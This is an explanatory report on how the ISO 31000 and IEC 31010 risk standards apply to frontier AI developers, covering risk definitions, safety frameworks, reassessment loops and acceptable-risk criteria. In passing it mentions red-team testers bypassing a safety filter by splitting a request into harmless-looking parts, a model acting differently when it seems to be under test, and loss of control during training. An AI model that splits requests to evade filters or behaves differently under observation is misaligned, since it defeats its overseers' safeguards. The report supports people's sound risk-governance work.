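# ISO 31000 and IEC 31010 Risk Management Standards Applied to Frontier AI Developers

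## The standards and the companies they would apply to

ISO 31000 is a sixteen-page international guideline for managing any kind of risk in any kind of organisation, from hospitals to mining companies. IEC 31010 is a companion document on techniques for assessing risk. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have used risk management standards for decades.

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Several of them publish policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a test finds one. They wrote these policies within a few years and mostly in their own terms. The standards need some adaptation for these companies because the harms that cause most concern in frontier AI would be catastrophic and have no past record from which to estimate their frequency.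 Those harms would also fall largely on outsiders, whereas ISO wrote its guideline for risks that an organisation itself faces.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, develops standards for electrical and electronic technology, and the two publish some documents jointly. Neither is a regulator, so a company can ignore their standards unless a law or contract requires it to comply.

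Technical committees, on which the national bodies have seats, draft the standards. ISO lists 62 participating and 25 observing members in its risk management committee, ISO/TC 262, and a formal link to the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence. The outside organisations in liaison with the committee are mostly associations of risk managers, accountants and auditors, and none is an AI developer.

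A standard begins as a committee draft, which the members study and comment on. Once the committee reaches consensus, which does not require unanimity, the text becomes a draft international standard and needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. A final draft then needs the same level of approval (ISO, 2026). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that published standards are reviewed every five years at ISO and every three to twelve years at IEC. The procedure is slow, but it gives dozens of countries the chance to object to the text. It also pushes a document like ISO 31000 towards generality, since every sentence has to suit every industry.

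In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which an auditor can check and record a failure against, while "should" marks a recommendation. ISO 31000 (*Risk management*, 2018) consists entirely of guidance. For example, it recommends that top management should identify "risk owners", the individuals with the accountability and authority to manage risk. Because this is a recommendation, an auditor could not record a failure against a developer that had not identified its risk owners.

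ISO 31000 makes recommendations, even though people sometimes describe them as requirements. ISO rules out using the standard for certification but offers it as guidance for internal and external audits and as a benchmark for an organisation's own practice. A company that advertises itself as ISO 31000 certified is claiming a status that ISO does not recognise. Private training bodies sell ISO 31000 certificates to individuals, but these attest only to the person's training.

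### The family of documents

ISO published the first edition of ISO 31000 in 2009, building on an earlier standard from Australia and New Zealand, and replaced it with the present edition in February 2018. Its companion, IEC 31010 (*Risk management*, 2019), carries the logos of both ISO and IEC. It gives guidance on choosing and applying risk assessment techniques, with a short summary of each and references to fuller descriptions. The 2019 edition covers more techniques than the 2009 edition and gives more detail on checking that a technique has worked as intended. IEC also removed the concepts that ISO 31000 already covers, so readers now need both documents.

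Three more documents complete the core of the family. ISO 31073:2022 is the vocabulary, which is free to read. ISO/TS 31050:2023 (ISO's *Risk management*, 2023) gives guidelines on managing emerging risk to make an organisation more resilient. TS stands for "technical specification", a type of document ISO uses where a subject is still developing. ISO/IEC 23894:2023 applies ISO 31000 to artificial intelligence, but it was drafted with narrow AI systems in mind, meaning systems built for one kind of task. The committee behind ISO 31000 has also produced guidance on business travel, legal risk and school trips, which shows how general ISO 31000 has to be.

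Three related documents outside the ISO 31000 family matter for frontier AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is guidance for standards writers on how to address safety. ISO 14971 sets out risk management for medical devices, where the person harmed is usually a patient and not the manufacturer. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's whole AI management system, including risk management, and companies can be certified to it, unlike ISO 31000.

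ISO 31000 is under revision. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Risk management*, gives 11 October 2024 as the project's start date. ISO's project record for the third edition, also titled *Risk management*, shows that the committee began its study and ballot of a draft on 7 January 2026, and a later ISO entry lists 1 March as the close of the comment period. ISO's page for the draft still showed the study and ballot stage in June 2026, and the British committee's page, BSI's *RM/1*, lists the revision as "drafting". Neither page shows a draft international standard, the stage at which the national bodies vote.

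In the previous revision, ISO reached that stage in February 2017 and published the standard a year later. At a similar pace, the third edition would appear in mid-2027 at the earliest. The draft's public abstract repeats the scope of the 2018 edition word for word and does not indicate what will change. The 2018 edition, which ISO last confirmed in 2023, remains current until the new one is published.

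It is harder to establish whether IEC 31010 is under revision. The Japanese Standards Association's *ISO/TC 262（リスクマネジメント）規格開発動向* (2025) marks ISO 31000 and the standard on legal risk as under revision, but not IEC 31010. This is weak evidence that IEC 31010 is not being revised, because the list follows the ISO committee's programme and IEC keeps its own. Still, IEC 31010 dates from 2019, which is well within IEC's range of review intervals.

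### What ISO 31000 contains

ISO 31000 has three parts: a set of principles, a framework and a process. Under the eight principles, risk management should be integrated into all the organisation's activities, structured and comprehensive, customised to the organisation, inclusive of stakeholders, and dynamic. It should also draw on the best available information, take account of human and cultural factors, and improve continually. Most of these principles are uncontroversial and so general that they are hard to fail. The principle on information is more demanding because it calls for explicit attention to the limitations and uncertainties of what the organisation knows. These limitations are substantial for a developer whose evidence consists mainly of tests on a model a few weeks old.

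In 2018, ISO cut the number of principles from eleven to eight and reworded the one on inclusiveness in a way that affects people outside the organisation. Under the 2009 version, stakeholders' views counted in determining the risk criteria, which an organisation uses to judge whether a risk is significant or acceptable. The 2018 version refers only to considering stakeholders' knowledge, views and perceptions. Consultation is still a step in the process, but the principle no longer links it to setting the risk criteria.

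The ISO 31000 framework covers the organisational arrangements for managing risk: leadership and commitment, integration into governance, design, implementation, evaluation and improvement. It is meant to ensure that someone with authority and a budget runs the risk management process and that the results reach decision-makers.

The process is what most people have in mind when they talk about ISO 31000. Its steps, in the order in which ISO sets them out, are these:

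1. Communication and consultation. The organisation informs people about its risks and asks for their views, on the understanding that the answers can influence decisions.
2. Scope, context and criteria. It decides what the assessment covers, examines its surroundings and its own workings, and sets its risk criteria.
3. Risk assessment, which has three parts. Risk identification finds the sources of risk, the events that could follow and their consequences. Risk analysis works out the nature of each risk and, where possible, its likelihood and consequences. Risk evaluation compares the results with the criteria.
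4. Risk treatment. The organisation chooses and carries out measures that change the risk. It can also avoid the risk altogether, share it with another party or accept it.
5. Monitoring and review.
6. Recording and reporting.

The numbering is a little misleading, because communication, monitoring and recording continue throughout the other steps, and ISO intends the whole process to be repeated.

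AI companies use several terms in this list differently. A "model evaluation" is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and it supplies evidence for risk analysis. Risk evaluation in ISO's sense begins only when someone compares the results with the criteria, so a developer can run many model evaluations without doing any risk evaluation. ISO uses "framework" to mean the arrangements inside the organisation, whereas a frontier safety framework is a published policy that covers parts of both the arrangements and the process.

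A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a filter on a model's answers or a lock on the server room. ISO notes that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. Likelihood is the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in numbers or words. This definition is deliberately broad so that an organisation can run the process without statistics, as it must when assessing a catastrophe that has never happened.

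### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be positive, negative or both, so a product that might sell twice as well as planned carries risk in this sense. Safety standards use a narrower definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which excludes unexpected successes.

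For many companies, the two definitions identify much the same risks. They can differ for a frontier developer because objectives always belong to someone. For example, a hypothetical company worth $100 billion might consider releasing a model that has a small probability of helping somebody cause $1 trillion of damage to other people. Measured against the company's financial objectives, the worst outcome is the loss of the company, so $10 trillion of damage would be no worse than $1 trillion. In the safety sense, it would be ten times as severe. The definitions also lead to different judgments about remedies. Insurance, or a contract that moves liability to customers, counts as treatment under ISO 31000 because it reduces the company's exposure, but it does nothing for the people who might be harmed.

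ISO's definition doesn't require this reading. Objectives can be of any kind, so a developer could adopt the objective that none of its models contributes to mass casualties. The process would then cover harm to outsiders directly. ISO's definition of a stakeholder also includes anyone who is affected by a decision or perceives themselves to be, which for catastrophic risk could be almost everyone. But the company chooses its objectives, and if it leaves out the safety of outsiders, it can complete every step correctly without ever considering the harm that matters most.

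*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for content, because Guide 51 offers more targeted guidance where human life is at stake. It also replaces ISO's term "treatment" with "mitigation", to exclude responses such as transfer or acceptance that do not themselves reduce harm. This seems the right way to read the standards for catastrophic risk. However, a developer that releases a model with some risk remaining has still accepted that risk, and the broader ISO vocabulary includes a term for that decision.

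### Frontier safety frameworks and how they compare

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Governments and companies formally backed the idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, six years after ISO published the current edition of ISO 31000.

The frameworks differ in their terms and details but work in broadly the same way. The company names a few areas of severe risk in advance, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each area it sets a capability threshold, a level of model capability that requires stated safeguards or decisions. It then tests its models against the threshold at stated points. For example, the threshold might be that a model can give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. If the tests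 suggest that a new model has reached that threshold, the company must put stronger protections in place before releasing it.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how many people they would harm. Two models with the same capability can pose very different risks if one is open to the public and the other has strict access controls. A company can have good reasons to use capability as a proxy for risk, mainly that it can test for capability but cannot easily estimate the number of future attackers. Someone still has to justify inferring risk from capability.

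In the 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues examined several questions, including whether the frameworks contain that argument. The 23 authors, from the University of Oxford, the research organisation SaferAI and other institutions, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. They also used Guide 51 and ISO 14971 where these added to the comparison, but excluded management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. They chose the five companies because their frameworks were among the oldest and most established, and they state that the choice implies no judgement of quality. The comparison covers the risk management system as a whole, then risk criteria, identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment.

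The memo finds that the companies' frameworks and the risk management standards complement each other. The frameworks are concrete and quick to change. They contain capability thresholds, a list of frontier risks, triggers for testing and, in some cases, channels for reporting incidents and provision for outside assessment. But they often leave implicit what the company means by risk, why it put a threshold where it did, and how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. The standards supply the vocabulary and structure for those basic questions, and many of them have long been used in high-stakes industries. However, they are abstract, their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind, and committees update them too slowly to keep pace with it. The memo recommends combining the two in future standards for frontier AI.

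The memo compares documents, so it can only show what companies have published. A developer may have a careful rationale for a threshold but keep it internal, or publish a good procedure and neglect it. The memo also used the 2025 versions of the frameworks. Companies revise these policies far more often than ISO revises a standard, so any gap the memo identifies may since have been closed and is worth checking against the current text. Several of the memo's authors work for standards organisations, which may slightly incline them to see the value of standards, although the memo openly discusses the standards' weaknesses.

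*Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, is broader. For each stage of the risk management process, it reviews the literature and describes what the stage involves, current practice, the difficulties frontier AI adds and the problems that remain unsolved. It also names the parties best placed to work on each problem, including developers, regulators, standards bodies and outside evaluators. Its general conclusion, less reassuring than the memo's, is that many of the questions a risk process needs answered are scientifically unsettled, and that some of the safety practices emerging at AI companies differ from established risk management and may undermine it.

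They sort the problems into three classes:

- those where scientific or technical consensus is lacking;
- those where frontier AI practice is out of line with established risk management frameworks, or challenges them;
- those where consensus and alignment exist and organisations nevertheless fall short in carrying the practice out.

Sorting the problems this way is useful because they have different remedies. If nobody can yet predict how people will misuse a general-purpose model, a stricter audit won't help, and researchers have to find a method first. A capability threshold with no stated link to likelihood and severity looks more like the second kind of problem. Developers and standards bodies would have to work that out together, and the standards could change as well as the companies. When everyone agrees that developers ought to document their models' intended uses and limitations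 and some don't, the remedy is more effort or pressure. An assessor can fairly judge a developer more harshly for this last kind of failure than for lacking a method that no one has invented yet.

The two studies share a lead author and several others, so their agreement on the main point, that frontier practice and the standards do not yet fit together, is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. The number of problems listed for a stage does not measure how well that stage is doing. Ziosi and colleagues caution that an area with few entries may be one that researchers understand too poorly to identify its problems. To keep the 2026 review manageable, they also left out communication, monitoring and recording, the steps outsiders most depend on to learn what a developer has done.

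## What the standards say about continuous and iterative assessment

It is easy to describe ISO 31000's advice on monitoring and repetition loosely. A reader might summarise the standard as asking for "continuous risk assessment", but the word "continuous" does not appear in the 2018 text. Instead, ISO makes four separate recommendations:

1. Repeat the steps within an assessment as the results require (clauses 6.1, 6.4.1 and 6.5.1).
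2. Monitor and review the risk management process and its outcomes, at every stage (clause 6.6).
3. Keep reviewing the risk criteria (clause 6.3.4).
4. Evaluate and improve the whole framework, meaning the organisational arrangements behind the process (clauses 5.6 and 5.7).

A developer can do one of these activities well and neglect the others. It might spend weeks testing and strengthening a model's safeguards before release, then never revisit the assessment. Or it might monitor for misuse every day but judge what it finds against criteria it hasn't reviewed for years. Either developer could truthfully call its risk assessment ongoing, so an assessor has to ask about each activity separately.

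The reason for this repetition is in clause 4 of ISO 31000, which lists "dynamic" among its principles. Risks can emerge, change or disappear as an organisation's circumstances change, and good risk management anticipates, detects, acknowledges and responds to those changes. An organisation can detect a change without acknowledging it. For example, a testing team may notice that a model has become more capable than the last assessment assumed, while the people planning the release still rely on that assessment. ISO 31000 adds that the response should be "timely" but does not define the word.

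### Continual and continuous

In careful English, something continuous goes on without a break, while something continual keeps recurring and may have gaps. A filter that checks every answer a model gives works continuously. A team that reads a sample of suspicious conversations each week monitors continually. ISO 31000 has a list of eight defined terms, and neither word is on it, so the ordinary meanings apply. ISO words its recommendations as follows:

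| Clause | Activity | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4(h), 5.7.2 | Improving risk management and its framework | "continually" |
| 5.6 | Measuring the framework's performance | "periodically" |
| 5.7.1 | Monitoring and adapting the framework | "continually" |
| 6.3.4 | Reviewing the risk criteria | "continually" |
| 6.5.2 | Reviewing risks that treatment cannot change enough | "ongoing" |
| 6.6 | Monitoring the process and its outcomes | "ongoing" |
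| 6.6 | Reviewing the process and its outcomes | "periodic" |

"Ongoing" is the vaguest of these words because it can describe either constant monitoring or weekly checks. A developer that monitors its models constantly therefore does more than the text clearly calls for.

The introduction to the 2009 edition recommended that organisations "continuously improve" their framework. ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the 2018 edition dropped the phrase. Little can be inferred from this, because ISO deleted the whole passage around the phrase, and the 2009 edition also had a clause headed "Continual improvement of the framework".

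The guidance on AI distinguishes more clearly between "continuous" and "continual". CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European adoption of ISO/IEC 23894, describes AI systems as undergoing "continuous learning" but uses "continual" for the improvement of risk management.

### Repeating steps within one assessment

ISO 31000 states in clause 6.1 that the risk management process is iterative in practice, although it is often presented as a sequence. Clause 6.4.1 applies the same idea to risk assessment. Under clause 6.4.4, an organisation that has compared a risk with its criteria may return to an earlier step, for example by analysing the risk further or reconsidering its objectives. For a developer, reconsidering objectives might mean giving up a plan to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

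The clearest loop is in clause 6.5.1, on risk treatment. The organisation chooses a treatment, puts it in place, assesses whether it works and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation treats the risk again.

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer adds a filter and asks testers to bypass it. They succeed by splitting their request into harmless-looking parts, so the developer limits the relevant answers to verified researchers and tests again. If the developer had stopped after adding the filter, it would have treated the risk without reassessing it.

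ISO also warns that a treatment can have unintended consequences and introduce new risks. In the same example, the filter might store every blocked conversation for staff to inspect. The company would then hold a collection of dangerous questions and partial answers that somebody could steal. Its next pass through the loop should cover that collection too.

IEC 31010 places a similar check earlier. Once an organisation has decided on its treatments, it can repeat the assessment to see whether the proposed measures would create other risks and whether the remaining risk would fall within its appetite. The standard uses "can", which in these documents expresses a possibility and is weaker than "should". Reassessing a proposal can catch a poor safeguard before anyone relies on it, but only testing the safeguard in operation can show that it works.

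### Monitoring and review

In Clause 6.6, ISO recommends that ongoing monitoring and periodic review both be planned parts of the risk management process, with clearly defined responsibilities. The work includes gathering and analysing information, recording results and giving feedback, and the results should feed into the organisation's performance management and reporting. A developer that relies on staff happening to notice problems on social media is therefore not doing what the clause describes, even if they notice quickly.

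ISO 31000 says that monitoring and review should take place "in all stages of the process". These are the stages of risk management, such as identification and treatment, rather than the stages of a model's life, such as training, internal use and release. A developer could therefore monitor every step of a single assessment before release and claim to have covered all the stages.

Clause 6.6 is also easy to misread because it concerns the process and its outcomes and does not mention the risks themselves. A company could satisfy a narrow reading by checking that its teams complete their assessments on time. Under clause 6.5.2, however, an organisation should also document the risk that remains after treatment and keep it under monitoring and review. This may matter more to a frontier developer than anything in clause 6.6, because it applies to models the developer has already released.

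### Reviewing the criteria

An organisation should set its risk criteria at the start of an assessment, but ISO calls them "dynamic" and recommends reviewing them continually and amending them if necessary. Criteria can become outdated, just as risk estimates can. For example, a limit that a company chose when it had a thousand users may be unsuitable once it has a hundred million.

The same freedom creates a problem when the harm would fall on people outside the organisation. Clause 6.3.4 does not restrict when an organisation may amend its criteria or in which direction. If a new model exceeds the developer's limit, the standard allows the developer to strengthen the safeguards, hold the model back or raise the limit. Raising the limit is usually the cheapest option.

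A developer may have legitimate reasons to raise a limit, for example if better evidence shows that the old one rested on a mistake. A sensible adaptation would be to set the criteria before the test results arrive and to treat any later change as a separate decision, with its own reasons and approval. ISO does not call for this separation. The next section covers how a developer should choose the criteria.

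### Evaluating and improving the framework

Under clause 5.6 of ISO 31000, an organisation should periodically measure its framework against its purpose, implementation plans, indicators and expected behaviour, and decide whether it is still suitable. Under clause 5.7, the organisation should adapt the framework to internal and external changes, turn any gaps into plans and tasks, and assign them to the people accountable for carrying them out.

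This kind of evaluation can reveal faults that no single assessment would show. Suppose a developer carries out ten careful assessments in a year but finishes six of them after the release decisions they were meant to inform. Each assessment might look sound on its own. Tracking the share of assessments that reached the decision-maker in time would expose the fault in the developer's arrangements.

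In 2009, ISO called this clause "Monitoring and review of the framework", which was easy to confuse with the monitoring and review of the process. ISO renamed it "Evaluation" in 2018. The new name avoids that confusion, but AI companies now have to distinguish evaluation of the framework from risk evaluation and from model evaluations. A company that reports "extensive evaluations" has usually tested its models and may never have evaluated its framework.

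A new version of a developer's frontier safety framework may change a capability threshold, which affects the criteria, and also change who reviews the test results, which affects the arrangements. An assessor should look at the two changes separately, because better arrangements don't justify a looser threshold. ISO/IEC 23894 gives no further guidance on this, since CEN-CENELEC's text for clauses 5.6 and 5.7 only states that the ISO 31000 guidance applies.

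### What ISO 31000 leaves open

ISO 31000 sets no interval for any of these activities, so "periodic" could mean weekly or every ten years. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is slightly more specific because it includes "determining the frequency of periodic review" in an organisation's plans. The organisation still chooses the frequency, but an assessor can check whether it has done so.

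The text also has no reassessment trigger, meaning a stated event or change that requires a new assessment before the next scheduled one. ISO 31000 comes closest in its foreword, which says that new experience, knowledge and analysis "can lead to a revision" of controls and other parts of the process. It also lists changes in context among the factors to consider when identifying risks. But even a large increase in a product's capabilities does not oblige an organisation to repeat its assessment.

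ISO also does not say when an organisation has done enough. An organisation may stop treating a risk once the remaining risk is acceptable, but it defines "acceptable" for itself. If no treatment is available, or none changes the risk sufficiently, ISO recommends that the organisation record the risk and keep it under ongoing review. This is odd, because ISO's own list of treatments includes avoiding the risk by not starting or continuing the activity, which an organisation can nearly always do, at least for its own products. On a reading that favours the company, a developer with an unacceptable risk and no adequate safeguard may continue the activity as long as it records the risk and keeps reviewing it.

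The standards don't require an organisation to halt work during a reassessment. IEC 31010 allows an organisation to tolerate some risks for a finite time, for example while it puts treatments in place. It recommends that the assessor be clear about how the organisation accepts a risk temporarily and how it will reconsider the decision. For a factory with a worn machine guard, a few weeks of extra care may be reasonable. Temporary acceptance is harder to justify for a developer whose model might be able to help someone cause mass casualties, since the harm could happen during those weeks. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take them back if the reassessment goes badly.

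These gaps exist because ISO 31000 is meant for organisations of all kinds, and any fixed interval would be wrong for most of them. The ISO working group revising the standard could add more direction in the third edition, but it faces the same difficulty. ISO 31000 has no rule on intervals or halts for a developer to break, but an assessor can fairly criticise a developer that has left these matters open for not having finished adapting the standard to its own work. The section on when to reassess covers the intervals and triggers that developers and lawmakers have chosen.

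### How to notice that an assessment is out of date

IEC 31010 contains the most practical method, in clause 6.4, which begins with two checks on a completed analysis. Verification means checking whether the analysis was done correctly, for example whether the calculations are sound. Validation means checking whether it was the right analysis for the purpose, with a suitable scope, credible assumptions and appropriate methods. A developer could accurately measure how often its model answers biology questions and still fail validation if the decision depends on whether the answers help a novice. IEC 31010 notes that for some situations these checks can involve independent reviewers.

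One suggested check is to compare the results with past or later experience. This is hard for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a first year without one is little evidence that analysts were right to expect it once in a thousand years. A developer can still check its smaller predictions, such as how often users will get past a safeguard, against what happens.

The next step is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. ISO and IEC recommend that the organisation identify the inputs that are critical and liable to change, and monitor them so that it can update the assessment and, if necessary, reconsider its decisions.

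A made-up calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a developer expects 200 serious attempts a year to misuse a model. It puts the chance of getting past the safeguards at 1% for each attempt, and the chance that the help obtained then leads to a disaster at one in a thousand. The expected number of disasters is:

200 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years.

Because the estimate multiplies three numbers, doubling any of them doubles the result, so the developer should watch the one that could change most or fastest. The number of attempts might double in a year. But if somebody publishes a reliable way round the safeguards, the 1% could become 50% overnight, and the expected rate would rise to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The developer should therefore monitor how well its safeguards hold and treat a sharp change in that figure as a trigger for reopening the assessment.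 This way of choosing triggers works only for inputs that the analysts thought to include, and all three numbers would be very uncertain in practice.

Clause 6.4.3 lists other uses of monitoring, including looking for early signs of the consequences that the assessment predicted and scanning for new risks. ISO and IEC also recommend periodic reviews to check whether the context or assumptions have changed and whether new information or methods are available. New methods matter a great deal in AI because a better way to draw out a model's abilities may show that an old assessment was wrong, even if the model has not changed.

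An assessment will miss some risks, and ISO/TS 31050 is meant for these. The 2023 final draft recommends continual scanning of changing circumstances and a system for collecting "weak signals or early warnings" in good time. For a developer, a weak signal might be a single credible report that a model behaved differently when it appeared to be under test. The draft acknowledges that scanning has limits, because some risks emerge with little prior visibility and people's biases affect how they interpret thin evidence.

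Where nobody can estimate likelihood reliably, the draft advises organisations to assess whether a risk is plausible and to strengthen their resilience. Assessing plausibility suits frontier AI well, since a developer can examine whether a chain of events is plausible without inventing a probability for it. The advice on resilience needs adapting, because ISO defines organisational resilience as the ability to absorb shocks, recover and adapt, and a developer could recover from an event that did lasting harm to others.

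CEN-CENELEC's text of ISO/IEC 23894 gives three reasons why dynamic risk management is especially important for AI: the systems themselves change, customers' expectations can change quickly, and so can legal requirements. It advises developers to keep track of further uses of their systems. Contracts and intellectual property can limit what a developer learns about its customers, so the text recommends recording those limits and updating them when business conditions warrant it. Lessons from individual AI projects should also reach the higher levels of the organisation.

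The standard also has an annex on the AI life cycle, which the OECD describes as an example mapping between the risk management processes and the stages of a system's life cycle. ISO and IEC's AI vocabulary divides the life cycle into stages from inception and development to deployment, operation, re-evaluation and retirement. The mapping helps with the ambiguity over "all stages" because a developer can use it to consider which risk activities belong to each stage. But the annex is informative, so developers are not obliged to reassess a system when it moves from one stage to the next. A frontier developer would also need finer divisions than a general life cycle provides, since a model can pose serious risks during training and internal use, before deployment.

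### Safety standards with firmer loops

ISO/IEC Guide 51 describes a loop with a stricter stopping condition. The designer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, then finds the hazards and estimates and evaluates the risk from each. If a risk is not tolerable, the designer reduces it and evaluates it again until it is. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, whereas ISO 31000 lets an organisation use criteria that reflect its own values and objectives. There is no ready statement of society's values on AI catastrophe, so a developer following Guide 51 would have to interpret them, but it could not stop merely because the remaining risk was acceptable to the company.

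The Guide 51 loop mainly helps people design a safe product. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, continues the work after the product is sold. It sets requirements, using "shall", so a manufacturer that claims to conform must have a system for actively collecting and reviewing information during and after production, including user reports and news of similar devices. If the information is relevant to safety, the manufacturer must decide whether to reassess known risks or assess new ones, and must consider action on devices already on the market.

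ISO 14971's main advantage over ISO 31000 is that it requires a decision when there is evidence of a safety problem, though it does not set a universal interval for reassessment or automatically stop sales when a reassessment begins. A frontier developer could voluntarily adopt the same requirement. It would be easier to apply to a model on the developer's own servers than to one whose weights are public, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the hosted model.

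### A checklist for the four demands

An assessor can answer the following questions from a developer's documents. Good answers would show that the developer carried out the process, though not that its judgments were right.

1. Iteration within an assessment: Do the records show a test of each important safeguard after the developer put it in place, followed by a decision on the remaining risk? Did anyone check whether the safeguard created new risks? If the developer stopped before the risk met its criteria, who approved that and why?
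2. Monitoring and review: Does a dated plan name what the developer monitors, who does the work and when the next review is due? Does it list the events that would bring the review forward, and state which work pauses in the meantime? Do past reviews record what changed as a result?
3. Review of the criteria: Does each version of the criteria have a date, an approver and reasons for any change? Were the criteria for a given model in force before its test results arrived?
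4. Evaluation and improvement of the framework: Which indicators did the developer use to judge whether its arrangements work, and what did they show? Does every gap have a named person, a deadline and evidence that the work is complete?

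## Setting the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk

ISO recommends in clause 6.3 that an organisation set the scope, context and criteria of a risk assessment before starting it. To set the criteria, the organisation first specifies "the amount and type of risk that it may or may not take". In clause 5.2, ISO leaves that amount to top management and expects the organisation to communicate it to stakeholders, so a developer that keeps its limit secret falls short of the guidance.

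### Scope for a general-purpose model

When defining the scope, an organisation should consider which decisions it has to make, the time and place, what the assessment includes and excludes, and how the work relates to other projects. The maker of an infusion pump can do this fairly easily, because it knows that nurses will use the pump to give drugs to patients and can list the mistakes the nurses are likely to make.

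A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about viruses, and customers build it into products that the developer never sees. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for frontier models, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and what software they connect to them. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

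The boundary of the system is also unclear. A customer may fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) and sell the result to another company. Developers have no standard way to list such dependencies or to divide responsibility where one company's product connects to another's. A risk can therefore go unexamined because each company assumes the other has covered it.

A developer can get round some of this by building the scope around its own decisions, which are few even when the uses are countless. It decides whether to start a large training run, whether to let staff use the resulting model and whether to release it. Each decision puts the model in a different context:

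- **Training.** Few people can reach the model, so the public cannot yet misuse it. But somebody could steal the weights, and Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that loss of control could begin at this stage. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it.
- **Internal use.** The company knows which tasks its staff give the model, which makes the scope easier to define. As Ziosi and colleagues note in their 2025 memo, internal use can still give rise to severe risks. For example, a staff version might have fewer filters than the public one and more access to the company's systems.
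- **Public release.** The developer loses sight of most uses, although contracts with customers and monitoring after release can supply some information. If it publishes the weights, it loses much of that information and the ability to withdraw the model.

A scope statement can be short. It might cover one model from the start of its final training run until the company deletes the weights, and include staff use, the public app and versions that customers have fine-tuned. It should give a reason for each exclusion. An assessor should probably read the exclusions first, because a company that leaves internal use out of scope won't find the risks of that use, however good its methods are.

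ISO notes that organisational factors can be a source of risk. A launch date that investors expect could be one such factor. The context outside the organisation includes the law, other developers' models and how well hospitals or power companies could withstand an attack.

The context also includes the people a decision could affect. The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues cites a standard from the engineering body IEEE that lists pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers among the people self-driving vehicles could affect. No such list would be complete for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

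### Company objectives and harm to outsiders

ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, and the risk criteria depend on those objectives too. The organisation should also consider its resources and capacity when setting the criteria. IEC 31010 includes a technique for this called risk bearing capacity, which is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A company with large cash reserves has a high capacity.

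A company's cash reserves are a sensible measure of how much risk it can take with its own money, but they have no bearing on how much harm outsiders can withstand.

Several academic critics object to the definition. In *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, Aven and Aven (2011) challenge basing the concept of risk on meeting defined objectives. The article *What is risk?* summarises their alternative, in which risk consists of events and their consequences, together with the uncertainty about them. Under this definition, a pandemic that a model helped to cause would count as a risk whether or not it frustrated any of the developer's objectives.

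The risk researcher Terje Aven argues in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* (2011) that the ISO vocabulary on which ISO 31000 rests fails in several ways. Aven and Ylönen observe in *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields* (2019) that standards like ISO 31000 are increasingly influential despite rather strong criticism of their quality.

ISO 31000 does not leave the criteria entirely to the company. When the company defines them, it should consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders (clause 6.3.4), and consultation should ensure that it considers different views (clause 6.2). Leadership should also help the company address both its obligations and its voluntary commitments (clause 5.2).

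Sixteen frontier developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A signatory that follows ISO 31000 has to take that promise into account when it sets its risk criteria.

This reply is only partly convincing. A company can consider a view and then reject it, and ISO gives no rule for when stakeholders' views conflict with the company's objectives. Ziosi and colleagues also report that methods for involving affected people systematically remain limited or underused. The committee responsible for ISO 31000 has a working group on societal risk management, but that does not change the current text.

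A more dependable remedy is to keep ISO 31000's sequence of steps but use the harm-based definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, as Ziosi and colleagues do in their 2026 review. The developer would then define its criteria in terms of harm to people. It could assess its commercial risks separately, so that nobody offsets expected deaths against expected profit.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the harm-based definition but consider benefits to society when deciding how much risk is acceptable. A model's potential to speed up medical research could then justify a higher limit, but somebody would have to argue for that limit openly. The definition does not set the limit, so it helps to look at industries that already have one.

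### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable probability of failure, so manufacturers cannot choose a more convenient figure. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Campos and colleagues convert this into one such failure in about 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft.

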